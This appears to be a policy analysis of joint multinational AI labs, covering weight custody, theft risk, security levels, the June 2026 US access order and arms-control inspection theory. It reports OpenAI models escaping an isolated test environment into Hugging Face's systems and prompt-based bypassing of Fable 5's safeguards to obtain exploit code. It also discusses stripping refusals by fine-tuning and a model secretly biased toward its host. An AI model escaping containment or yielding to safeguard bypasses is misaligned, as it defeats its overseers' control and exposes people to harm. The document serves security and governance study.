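# Inspecting a Jointly Owned AI Model: Member States' Access Rights and the Single Secured Copy

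## Joint AI labs, model weights and what members can ask for

A joint AI lab is an AI developer that several states fund and oversee together, much as European governments fund the physics laboratory CERN. None appears to exist yet, but several researchers have drawn up plans for one. The plans all raise the question of what each funding state may see, test or take home once the lab has built a powerful model. The model is a computer file, and each member state that keeps a copy on its own soil adds a place from which somebody could steal it. A member without a copy has to rely on the host state, the member on whose territory the file and the computers are located.

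In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue for pooling money in this way. They address "bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing capacity, but not enough capacity to keep up alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. A bridge power can buy American or Chinese models and risk the supplier restricting them, or hold back and fall behind. Abecassis and colleagues think a joint lab is the only way to avoid that choice at a bearable cost.

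There is no joint lab to observe, so the evidence has to come from proposals, from disputes and security failures at private labs, from technical experiments, and from older inspection regimes, especially the nuclear one. These are very different kinds of evidence, and a proposal shows only what somebody thinks would work.

### What weights are and why copying them is cheap

A large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), describes the weights as the billions of parameters that represent a model's knowledge. During training, a lab's computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model, compare its guesses with the right answers, and adjust each weight slightly to improve the next guess. They repeat this for weeks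 or months. The lab can then save the weights in an ordinary file.

Producing that file is expensive. Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimate of $480 million for the training run behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and assume that the cost of a leading run will keep multiplying by 2.4 each year, as it has historically. That gives about $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, plus $20.6 billion in 2028 for the computers. They warn that the method is rough, and some of the other forecasts they cite are higher. A lab also pays for many experiments and failed attempts.

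Copying costs almost nothing by comparison. The American research organisation RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, take up terabytes of storage. A hypothetical two-terabyte model would fit on a disk that costs less than a laptop, and a ten-gigabit connection would carry it in under half an hour. To use it, a thief would then need only chips to run it on and the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights are combined. The chips cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the prices RAND quoted in 2024, and RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights.

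The owner also cannot recover a copy once someone else has it. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and whoever has the copy can make more. A promise to delete the file is hard to check because nobody can show that no other copy survives. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It relied on press reports about models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

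The new holder can also use the model without the company's supervision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and shut accounts. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, shut accounts after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Once the weights are in other hands, the company can no longer do either for that copy, and the user can remove the restraints that the company trained into it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless".

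The size of the weights helps the defender. If hardware limits the outgoing connection to ten megabits a second, the same hypothetical two-terabyte file takes more than eighteen days to get out, which leaves time for somebody to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought this limit was an extremely useful barrier that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought it was both ineffective and a serious nuisance.

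### One copy means one perimeter

The phrase "a single copy" is slightly misleading. Chips need the weights in their memory to run the model, and one group of chips can serve only so many users at once. A lab with many users therefore loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, and it also keeps backups. RAND listed five settings in which a lab has to protect a model: training, research on the trained model, internal use, public access over the internet, and "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model on its own machines.

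A joint lab could promise a single secured copy in a looser sense, with every running instance and backup inside one guarded perimeter under one custodian. In 2024 RAND advised companies to do a milder version of this, holding all copies on a small number of monitored systems with controlled access, because good security around most copies helps little if a less secure one exists elsewhere. A national copy, meaning a full set of weights that a member keeps on its own territory, amounts to on-premises deployment with a government as the separate organisation.

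### What a member can ask for

Members will want different levels of access, ranging roughly from a written report to a full copy of the model weights. RUSI (2026), a London defence think tank, worked with 39 experts on the similar problem of outside evaluators' access to models at private labs, and produced a matrix that sets kinds of access against kinds of risk.

**Test results.** The least demanding request is for the lab's own findings on, say, whether the model helps people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. A member wants these because its own population would also be exposed to an accident or theft. The lab gives up little by sharing them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a joint project could show redacted results even to hostile states, to reassure them without giving up an advantage. But the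 member has to trust whoever ran the tests.

**Black-box queries.** A member that doubts the results will want to put its own questions to the model and read the answers. This black-box access does not directly reveal anything about the weights. States already seek similar access from private labs. A US order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, 2026).

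**White-box study on site.** Queries alone cannot settle every suspicion about a model. Abecassis and colleagues point out that a developer's choices about training data, and about which behaviour to reward, carry over into every application that others build on the model. In a joint lab, the worry would be that the model quietly favours one member, most obviously the host. For example, it could give sound advice on nearly everything but slant its answers when a trade dispute with the host comes up. Someone who can only query the model would have to happen to ask the right question. An inspector with white-box access can examine the weights and the model's internal activity, or alter the weights and see what changes, and can do so at the host's site without taking anything away.

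**Training records and data.** A member may also ask which documents, human judgements and training steps went into the model, and in what order the steps were taken. These records help to trace a bias to its source. They also show how to build the next model, which makes them part of what the members paid for and more sensitive than their place on the ladder suggests. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), knowledge of this kind generally cannot be isolated as one digital object, as weights can. It is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation or from a glance at a screen. Searching inspectors for disks does not prevent them from remembering what they saw.

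A member state may want its own copy of the model as insurance, because it could lose the service in a dispute if it depends on computers in another country. Abecassis and colleagues list degraded service and a full cut-off among the dangers of relying on foreign models. A member may also want a return on the money it contributed. Belfield expects that member states and companies may want the weights themselves, and notes that running a model in several countries could be more efficient and shorten delays for users. Whoever holds a local copy could also adapt the model to local needs.

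Of these motives, only protection against the host seems to require a copy at home, because nothing that stays wholly under the host's control can provide it. A member can check the model for safety or bias at the host's site, if the host gives it genuine access, and can take its return as low-priced access or a share of the profit.

### What three proposals provide

The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves open how members would get access to the models. In a note, they write that the founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally and give members access, release them openly, or combine these options. For illustration, they assume licensing. Central operation is compatible with a single secured copy, while open release would make guarding any particular copy pointless. Licensing is compatible with a single copy if the licence covers a service, but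 not if it covers the file. The Blueprint does say that members could contribute money, computers, data or staff, and receive licensing rights and access in proportion. It also envisages a few core facilities, fewer than there are members. The vagueness about access makes the plan easier to sign, but the founders would have to settle the question before the first model existed, when nobody yet knew how dangerous it would be.

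Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models on jointly purchased chips. He gives two ways of sharing the models. In the first, users in all member states would reach the model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the central computers and receive answers. He says this would improve information security and reduce the risk of misuse. In the second, the partnership would transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each member state. The licensee could adapt the model and sell access within its country. Monitors would check that it did not copy the weights further or train dangerous abilities into the model.

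He compares the transfer to a central enrichment plant that sends low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The comparison holds for the institutions but not for the material. Diverting uranium leaves a measurable shortfall in the stock. An inspector who counted files the way the IAEA counts fuel would not notice that someone had copied a model, because the original would still be there.

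Belfield acknowledges that the computers would be in the United States, that American security agencies would guard them, and that the US government would probably make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could then only complain or leave. For a member that fears being cut off, API access on these terms offers little more than a contract with an American company does now, and the member would also have helped pay for the lab.

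The philosopher William MacAskill takes up that imbalance in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation where he works. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He calls his proposed project "Intelsat for AGI", after the body that states set up to run communications satellites, on which he models it. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight 15 per cent between them. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment.

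His protections for the smaller members are more physical than legal. If it proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. MacAskill says the encryption is there to guard against the United States seizing the project. To prevent theft by outsiders, he asks only for very strong security. If the data centres in several countries all ran the model, that security would have to cover several sites instead of one.

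Releasing weights, deploying a model and setting its basic values all count as major decisions, and the draft treaty calls for constraints that keep the model from being loyal to any one country or person. In the body of the proposal, a major decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only the votes. Votes follow equity, so if only the founders had taken up their shares, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, about 78 per cent, and would exceed two-thirds on its own. The smaller founders' veto therefore depends on the consent requirement that the draft treaty omits. MacAskill presents the proposal as unfinished and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, so the omission may be an oversight.

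### How strong the perimeter would have to be

All these arrangements depend on somebody being able to guard the weights. The usual measure of that ability is a scale of five security levels that RAND published in 2024, each defined by the strongest attacker the system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
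| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

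A joint lab with a dangerous model would need SL4 or SL5, since foreign intelligence services are the most obvious groups to try to steal it. Belfield ranks an allied project above private companies on security but below a project run by a single state. More members mean more people with some claim to enter the lab. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that a secure lab must cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Under the strict view, if nine members each had three resident inspectors with access to the weights, those 27 people would take up most of the allowance and leave few places for engineers.

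Private labs give the best indication of what security is achievable. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met even SL3, and RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" that year. Security has improved since, though it is hard to say how much. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from mid-2026, puts the leading American companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic at or near SL4, but this is one commentator's judgement, not an audit. According to the same article, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. The group used the model, but nothing in the account suggests that it took the weights. A joint lab would face a similar risk, because every member's testers would be outsiders with legitimate access, much like the contractor.

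RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out 262 controls that an organisation could introduce step by step within six to twelve months, which suggests that SL3 is not yet routine. The companies' stated goals are also modest. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends only level 2 for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks. The reason it gives is that well-resourced states might want these models, but on RAND's definitions level 2 would not stop those states. The framework does recommend level 4 once models can automate AI research, on the understanding that the whole field adopts it.

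SL5 was until recently only an aspiration, but engineers can now write specifications for it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), in May. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) followed with a design for a facility that runs an already trained model at that level, using one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. RAND's researchers say that builders could start now with proven technology. They also list the drawbacks, which are limited outside connections, software that stays fixed, and tight restrictions on who may physically enter. A member state that wanted to send its own inspectors, with their own testing software, would conflict with all three.

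## What a second copy protects against and what it exposes

A member wants its own copy mainly because it fears that the host state might one day cut off its access. In June 2026 the US government took a similar step against the foreign users of a private American lab.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The lab was Anthropic, which had released two models on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that both share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that would use it to find and repair software weaknesses. Europe had only just joined that group. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey date this to 2 June in *Access is Not Safety*, and name the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO among the bodies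 that gained access to Mythos.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), former White House AI czar David Sacks spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tried, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

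On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that this covered foreigners living in the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

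The Commerce Department's order treated queries to a model as exports, which was a new legal position. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to citizens of every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

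Three days after the letter, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, where diplomats discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would exempt some foreigners from the ban. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* cites unnamed sources who said that the partners could be countries or companies, and that delegates had raised the idea mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports President Macron's argument that wider access was in Washington's own interest, since nobody would buy American AI that might be cut off at any moment.

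Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved that model for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but not everyone who had lost access to Mythos 5 regained it. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners, and *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) found European allies still pressing for access as NATO prepared to meet in Ankara on 7 July.

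### What a similar order would do to a joint lab

Suppose a joint lab had its only copy in one member state, and that state's government issued a similar order. The order would bar the engineers and inspectors sent by the other members from their own lab's model, because they would be foreign nationals. Rozenshtein points out that if a model's weights never leave the company's servers, an export control on the weights alone would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them, and would mostly affect foreign staff. In a joint lab, the other members could therefore lose the service and their own people inside the building at the same time, leaving no one there to tell them what the host was doing with the model.

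The host could also cut off one member during a trade dispute and leave the others connected, because a joint lab would know which connection belonged to which government. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut everyone out. The joint lab's remaining members would have less reason to protest than the G7 governments had in June.

A treaty could forbid such an order, a protection that a private company's customers lack, but it might not hold in an emergency. The June order rested on existing powers in American law, and the government published neither the letter nor the criteria behind it at the time. The episode lasted about eighteen days, much less time than an international court or arbitration panel usually takes to rule.

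A member with a copy at home could have kept the model running through those eighteen days. Its legal position would have been less secure, because the letter also required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country. A government that already has the file can ignore that requirement, but it then risks losing updates, technical help and new chips. Access to chips matters more as time passes. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain buyers headquartered in the US, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If one of those countries joined an allied lab and kept a copy, it would still need US permission to expand the computers that run it.

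One episode at one company is weak evidence of how a host would treat its treaty partners. The American government also had reasons to end the ban quickly. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. The host of a joint lab would also risk losing its partners' money.

But even a short interruption can change what allies build. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft that has not been peer reviewed, compares the June order with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with Washington. The paper concludes that allies never find assurances of continued access fully credible.

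If they are right, refusing national copies may not keep the number of powerful models down. Members who cannot trust the host may pay for a separate model, perhaps with worse security. The custodian has to weigh nine copies of one model against this outcome, which the June order made more likely.

### Seizure, loss and a single target

The host could go further than denying access and take over the site. A lab and its government can disagree over how a model should be used. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon then put the company on a supply chain blacklist. If the members of a joint lab had agreed to a similar refusal, the host would have soldiers and police nearby who could seize the only copy. A second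 copy elsewhere would let the other members keep using the model, but it would not stop the host from using the copy it had seized.

A single site can also burn down, be sabotaged, or end up in a war zone. Replacing a lost model would mean repeating the training run, which would cost billions of dollars at the prices Abecassis and colleagues project. An encrypted backup on disks in a distant vault is enough to protect against fire, and it exposes the model much less than a second running system does. The vault has to be in another country to protect against the host's government.

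This argument weakens with each extra copy. If each site had, for illustration, a 5 per cent chance every year of becoming unusable for the members, whether through an accident, a war or a government order, then members relying on one site would have a one in 20 chance of losing it in a given year. If the sites fail independently, the chance of losing two in the same year is one in 400, and the chance of losing three is one in 8,000. The second copy therefore gives most of the protection, the third adds a little, and further copies add almost nothing.

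But governments do not act independently of each other. If the first host asked a close ally to shut the second site as well, the ally might agree. If the chance of that were one in four, the yearly risk of losing both sites to such an order would be 5 per cent times a quarter, or 1.25 per cent, which is five times the risk calculated by assuming independence.

A single site also attracts attackers. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listed reasons for China to steal frontier AI. The best models now give a tactical advantage in hacking, the companies hold thousands of newly discovered, unrepaired software vulnerabilities, and outsiders could not try Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. A joint lab with one copy would put all of these targets in one building. The lab could remove some of the motive by letting outsiders,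 even rivals, see reliable test results.

### The arithmetic of theft

To the custodian, each of these extra copies is another place a thief could try. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance every year of having its weights stolen. This figure and the numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody knows the true figure for any lab, and RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a site can stop rather than how likely one is to get in.

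With one site, the yearly risk of theft is 5 per cent. With nine independent sites, each at the same risk, the chance that no copy is stolen in a year is 0.95⁹, or about 0.63, so the chance that at least one is stolen is about 37 per cent. The general formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly risk at each site and n is the number of sites. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 per cent with one site and 90 per cent with nine.

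Treating all sites as equally secure is generous, because a custodian with long experience and a large budget will probably guard its copy better than a smaller member would. Suppose the custodian's site has a 2 per cent risk of theft each year and the eight other sites have a 10 per cent risk each. The chance that no copy is stolen in a year is 0.98 × 0.9⁸, or 0.42, so the chance of at least one theft is 58 per cent. Making the custodian's site perfectly safe would lower that only to 57 per cent.

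An attacker can target the weakest member. If eight sites each have a 2 per cent risk of theft and the ninth has a 25 per cent risk, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 36 per cent, about the same as for nine sites at 5 per cent. Members also have weak incentives to prevent this, because each government pays the full cost of guarding its own copy while the harm from a theft falls on all of them. To correct this, the lab would have to set a common security standard and inspect members' compliance. A member that wanted its own copy to escape outside control would probably resent such inspections.

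The 37 per cent yearly chance that the weights get out at least once also assumes that the nine sites' risks are independent. If all nine run the same software, one unknown flaw may open all of them. Suppose such a flaw accounts for 2 points of each site's 5 per cent yearly risk. Every site holds the same weights, so a thief who uses the flaw gains nothing by stealing from more than one site. The yearly chance then drops to about 26 per cent. If the sites had all their weaknesses in common, it would be 5 per cent, the same as for one site.

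The 5 per cent would probably rise, because an attacker has more reason to look for a flaw that gives access to nine sites, and nine teams of administrators have more chances to leak the details. Shared software also undoes some of the benefit of having backups, because one attack could disable all the sites in the same week.

Having the same engineers look after several sites keeps the number of people with access small, but a spy who recruits one of them can reach every site that person can enter. Separate teams avoid this but require more insiders. Nine sites with a team of twenty each would have 180 people with access, whereas the stricter of RAND's interviewees wanted to limit access to the low tens.

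Defenders of national copies can fairly object that a single site would face every attacker, so its risk would be higher than 5 per cent. But that risk would have to rise above 37 per cent before nine independent sites, each with a 5 per cent risk, became the safer choice. The lab could also spend on the single site what it would otherwise have spread over nine.

### What the holder of a copy can do with it

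A member can misuse a copy that it holds legitimately, so theft is only part of the custodian's worry. Most of the safeguards on a modern model are outside the weights, so a copy doesn't include them. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and that training is in the weights. But it also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful, and its staff review stored conversations for patterns of misuse, which is why it keeps data from Fable 5's customers for thirty days.

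If a member ran the weights on its own machines, the only safeguards would be the model's trained refusals and whatever else the member chose to install. The member could also remove the refusals by training the model further on examples of compliance. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A government that received the weights of a well-behaved public version would therefore have most of what it needed for the restricted one. It might have a legitimate reason to want that, since defenders also need a model that will find security flaws without refusing.

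Central control also makes repairs easier. Within about two weeks of the June order, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 per cent of cases, and it could put the classifier on its own servers. With nine national copies, nine governments would have to install the repair, and some might not, because the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

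Each holder would also have to prevent accidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a separate company. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the environment. They conclude that much of the near-term danger depends on how an organisation deploys and contains a model. If a company with OpenAI's experience can get this wrong, a joint lab should expect mistakes from at least some of nine national operators.

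#### Leaving with the copy

Governments change, and a country that joins as a close ally may no longer be one when it leaves ten years later. A member that only used the service loses access on leaving, but a member with its own copy keeps a working model. A treaty could require it to delete the file, but deletion would be hard to check, and the limits it had accepted on further training or sharing would then depend on its goodwill. An invading army could also seize a member's copy, even if the member never withdrew.

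The possibility of leaving also affects how members treat each other while they stay. A dissatisfied member of Belfield's partnership can only complain or leave if it has no copy, but a member with a copy can threaten to leave with the model, which gives it some bargaining power that its share of the votes may not. Smaller members will see this as a reason to have copies, while the custodian will see it as a reason not to.

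A rule against national copies can stop other members from leaving with the weights, but it can't stop the host state. The host has the most opportunity to take the model because the only copy is already on its territory.

### Whether anyone can still watch the model's use

Even when nobody steals anything or leaves, the lab may want to know what people are doing with the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that verifying many such agreements would require inspectors to monitor inference, meaning every run of every copy of a finished model. An inspector who monitors eight copies but does not know about a ninth cannot rule out that someone is using the model to design weapons. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider it promising to keep the weights inside a data centre with strong security and to monitor that data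 centre closely.

They do not claim that states can monitor use only if the weights stay in a few places. That stronger conclusion also requires assuming that outsiders would never find every copy once the weights had spread. This seems reasonable, because the weights are cheap to copy and store.

For this argument, who controls the sites matters more than how many there are. In principle, a custodian could put its own staff into nine declared data centres and record what each one ran. Scher and Thiergart think some low-tech measures could start at once, such as having inspectors count chips and install cameras, provided the inspectors can get into the building. A sovereign government with a national copy can turn them away, or let them watch one machine while another runs elsewhere. Two sites where the same custodian controls access and logs are easier to monitor than one site in a state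 that keeps the custodian out.

The report assesses proposals but does not test them. It warns that most of the verification methods it covers need years of development, and it was written mainly with agreements between rivals like the United States and China in mind. The difficulty would be smaller for a joint lab, since its members could write the right of entry into the founding treaty before any of them had a copy to protect.

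### If open models catch up anyway

Companies, mostly Chinese ones at present, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If these match the joint lab's model within a few months, a thief gains little by stealing it, and protecting it so carefully achieves little. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing on the website Lawfare after the June order, argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the failed American attempt in the 1990s to restrict the export of strong encryption. People published the methods and shared the software, and the government had given up most of the restrictions by 2000.

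The June affair gives this view some support. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was among the models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit in Anthropic's tests. For that task, the order had cut foreigners off from a capability they could get elsewhere.

In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights by the end of the month. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint assessment of the model by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. One part used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result possible on these tasks, which is to run any program the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41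 on average. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network where a complete break-in takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten.

Woodward and Rogoyski mention two weaknesses in the comparison. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would not have got the same results. Kimi K3's overall score comes from only one benchmark, so it is uncertain.

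These gaps in ability do not convert directly into months, but they do suggest that the answer depends on what is being kept secret. Open models had already caught up on finding the sort of vulnerability in the Amazon report. They were still well behind on full exploits, which a custodian would most want to guard. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the remaining gap as real but narrowing.

A short lag would reduce the risk of theft for every arrangement without changing their ranking. If the secret is worth protecting for only six months, a single site with a 5 per cent annual risk of theft has a 2.5 per cent chance of losing it in that time. With nine independent sites, each with the same annual risk, the chance that at least one loses it is 21 per cent, about eight times as high.

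A short lag also weakens the member's case for its own copy. If a published model is nearly as good, a member that the host has cut off can download it and run it at home. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one hedge among several, but warn that Beijing could restrict future releases by Chinese companies. A national copy of the joint lab's model would also fall behind other developers' models once the host stopped sending new versions, so it would protect the member for a year or two but not for a decade.

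### One site, a few sites, or a copy for every member

The table compares three arrangements for a lab with nine members. The theft figures use the illustrative risk of 5 per cent a year at each site and assume that the sites are independent.

| | One site | Two or three sites, one custodian | A copy for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a theft | 5% | 10–14% | 37% |
| The host cuts off the others | All of them lose the service | Service continues if another host refuses to join in | Each member runs its own copy |
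| A member leaves | It keeps nothing, unless it is the host | It keeps nothing, unless it hosts a site | It keeps a working model |
| Use of the model | One place to watch | A few places, one set of logs | Each government decides what others see |
| Threat handled worst | Cut-off or seizure by the host | Seizure of a site by any one of its hosts | Theft from the weakest member |

The single site protects the model well against theft but gives the other members little protection against the host, which could cut them off. The nine copies protect every member from being cut off, but they make theft more likely, and even the best-guarded member can do little to reduce that risk. They are also the hardest arrangement to monitor.

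Two or three sites under one custodian would give the members nearly all the protection that extra copies can provide, with two to three times the theft risk of a single copy. The main weakness is that each host government could seize the site on its territory. If one did, the other sites would keep the service running, but two or three governments instead of one could take a complete model and use it as they pleased.

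A lab without American participation may need a few sites from the start. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that no single European site can supply the power for a frontier training run, or is likely to soon. They hope to solve this with distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same run, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest versions at the scale of the largest models. In a common form, each data centre trains its own full set of weights and periodically merges it with the others. If members trained a model that way, full copies would exist in several countries before the members had agreed on who should have one.

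Which country hosts the second copy would matter more than the exact number of sites. In MacAskill's plan, half the computing power would be outside the United States, but the eight other founders are all close American allies. A site in one of those countries would survive a fire in Virginia, but it is much less certain that it would keep running if the US government asked the host to shut it down. The smaller members would want a second copy to protect them against that risk.

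## What each level of inspection finds and what it gives away

Wherever the copies of a joint lab's model are kept, most members will have to judge it by inspecting it on somebody else's premises. An inspection reassures them only if it reveals something, but what it reveals may also help them build a rival model or break into the lab. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for a century, and political scientists have a theory about it.

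### How much openness a deal can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep buying weapons when an agreed limit would leave both sides better off. They argue that states reject limits because inspections that reveal enough to rule out cheating may also reveal enough to give the other side an advantage in a war. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is insufficient in their view because a state can make cheating visible by opening its bases and factories to inspectors.

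In their model, state A wants to prevent state B from building a new weapon. In every round, A either takes a costly step, such as attacking or building up its own arms, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in the weapon. An investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ, which is low when A has to rely on spies and satellites and higher when B opens its sites. But inspectors may also learn where B is weak, which improves A's prospects in a war.

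Without a deal B invests, and A either responds or puts up with it. Under a deal A rewards B for staying unarmed, and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. B will keep its word if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and the most A can offer as a reward. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than with A's punishment. The factor δ, a little below 1, makes the next round's gains count slightly less than this round's. The left side is therefore the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's temptation to cheat.

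With invented values of 0.95 for δ, 0.2 for λ, 0.1 for k, 2 for S and 5 for G, B stays honest if A would detect a failed attempt at least 31 per cent of the time. If the weapon is worth twice as much to B, so that G is 10, the required detection rate rises to 93 per cent. Spies and satellites might detect 31 per cent of failed attempts, but detecting 93 per cent probably requires inspectors.

Inspectors must also not learn so much that A would do better by using that knowledge to attack or arm than by keeping the deal. Openness therefore has a minimum, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, and a maximum, the security requirement. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection can support a deal, even though both states would gain from one. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two states would always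 reach a deal.

In a joint lab, the members are in A's position, and the lab and its host are in B's. The members want to know whether the model has a dangerous ability or a bias towards the host. The host wants to protect the weights and the knowledge of how to train them. The comparison is imperfect, since Coe and Vaynman had rivals in mind, and the members of a joint lab are partners who paid for the model they want to inspect. But some members will have AI companies of their own, and any member might leave.

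### Three tests from history

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear for his life. Inspectors had to enter his presidential palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide, and invaded in 2003.

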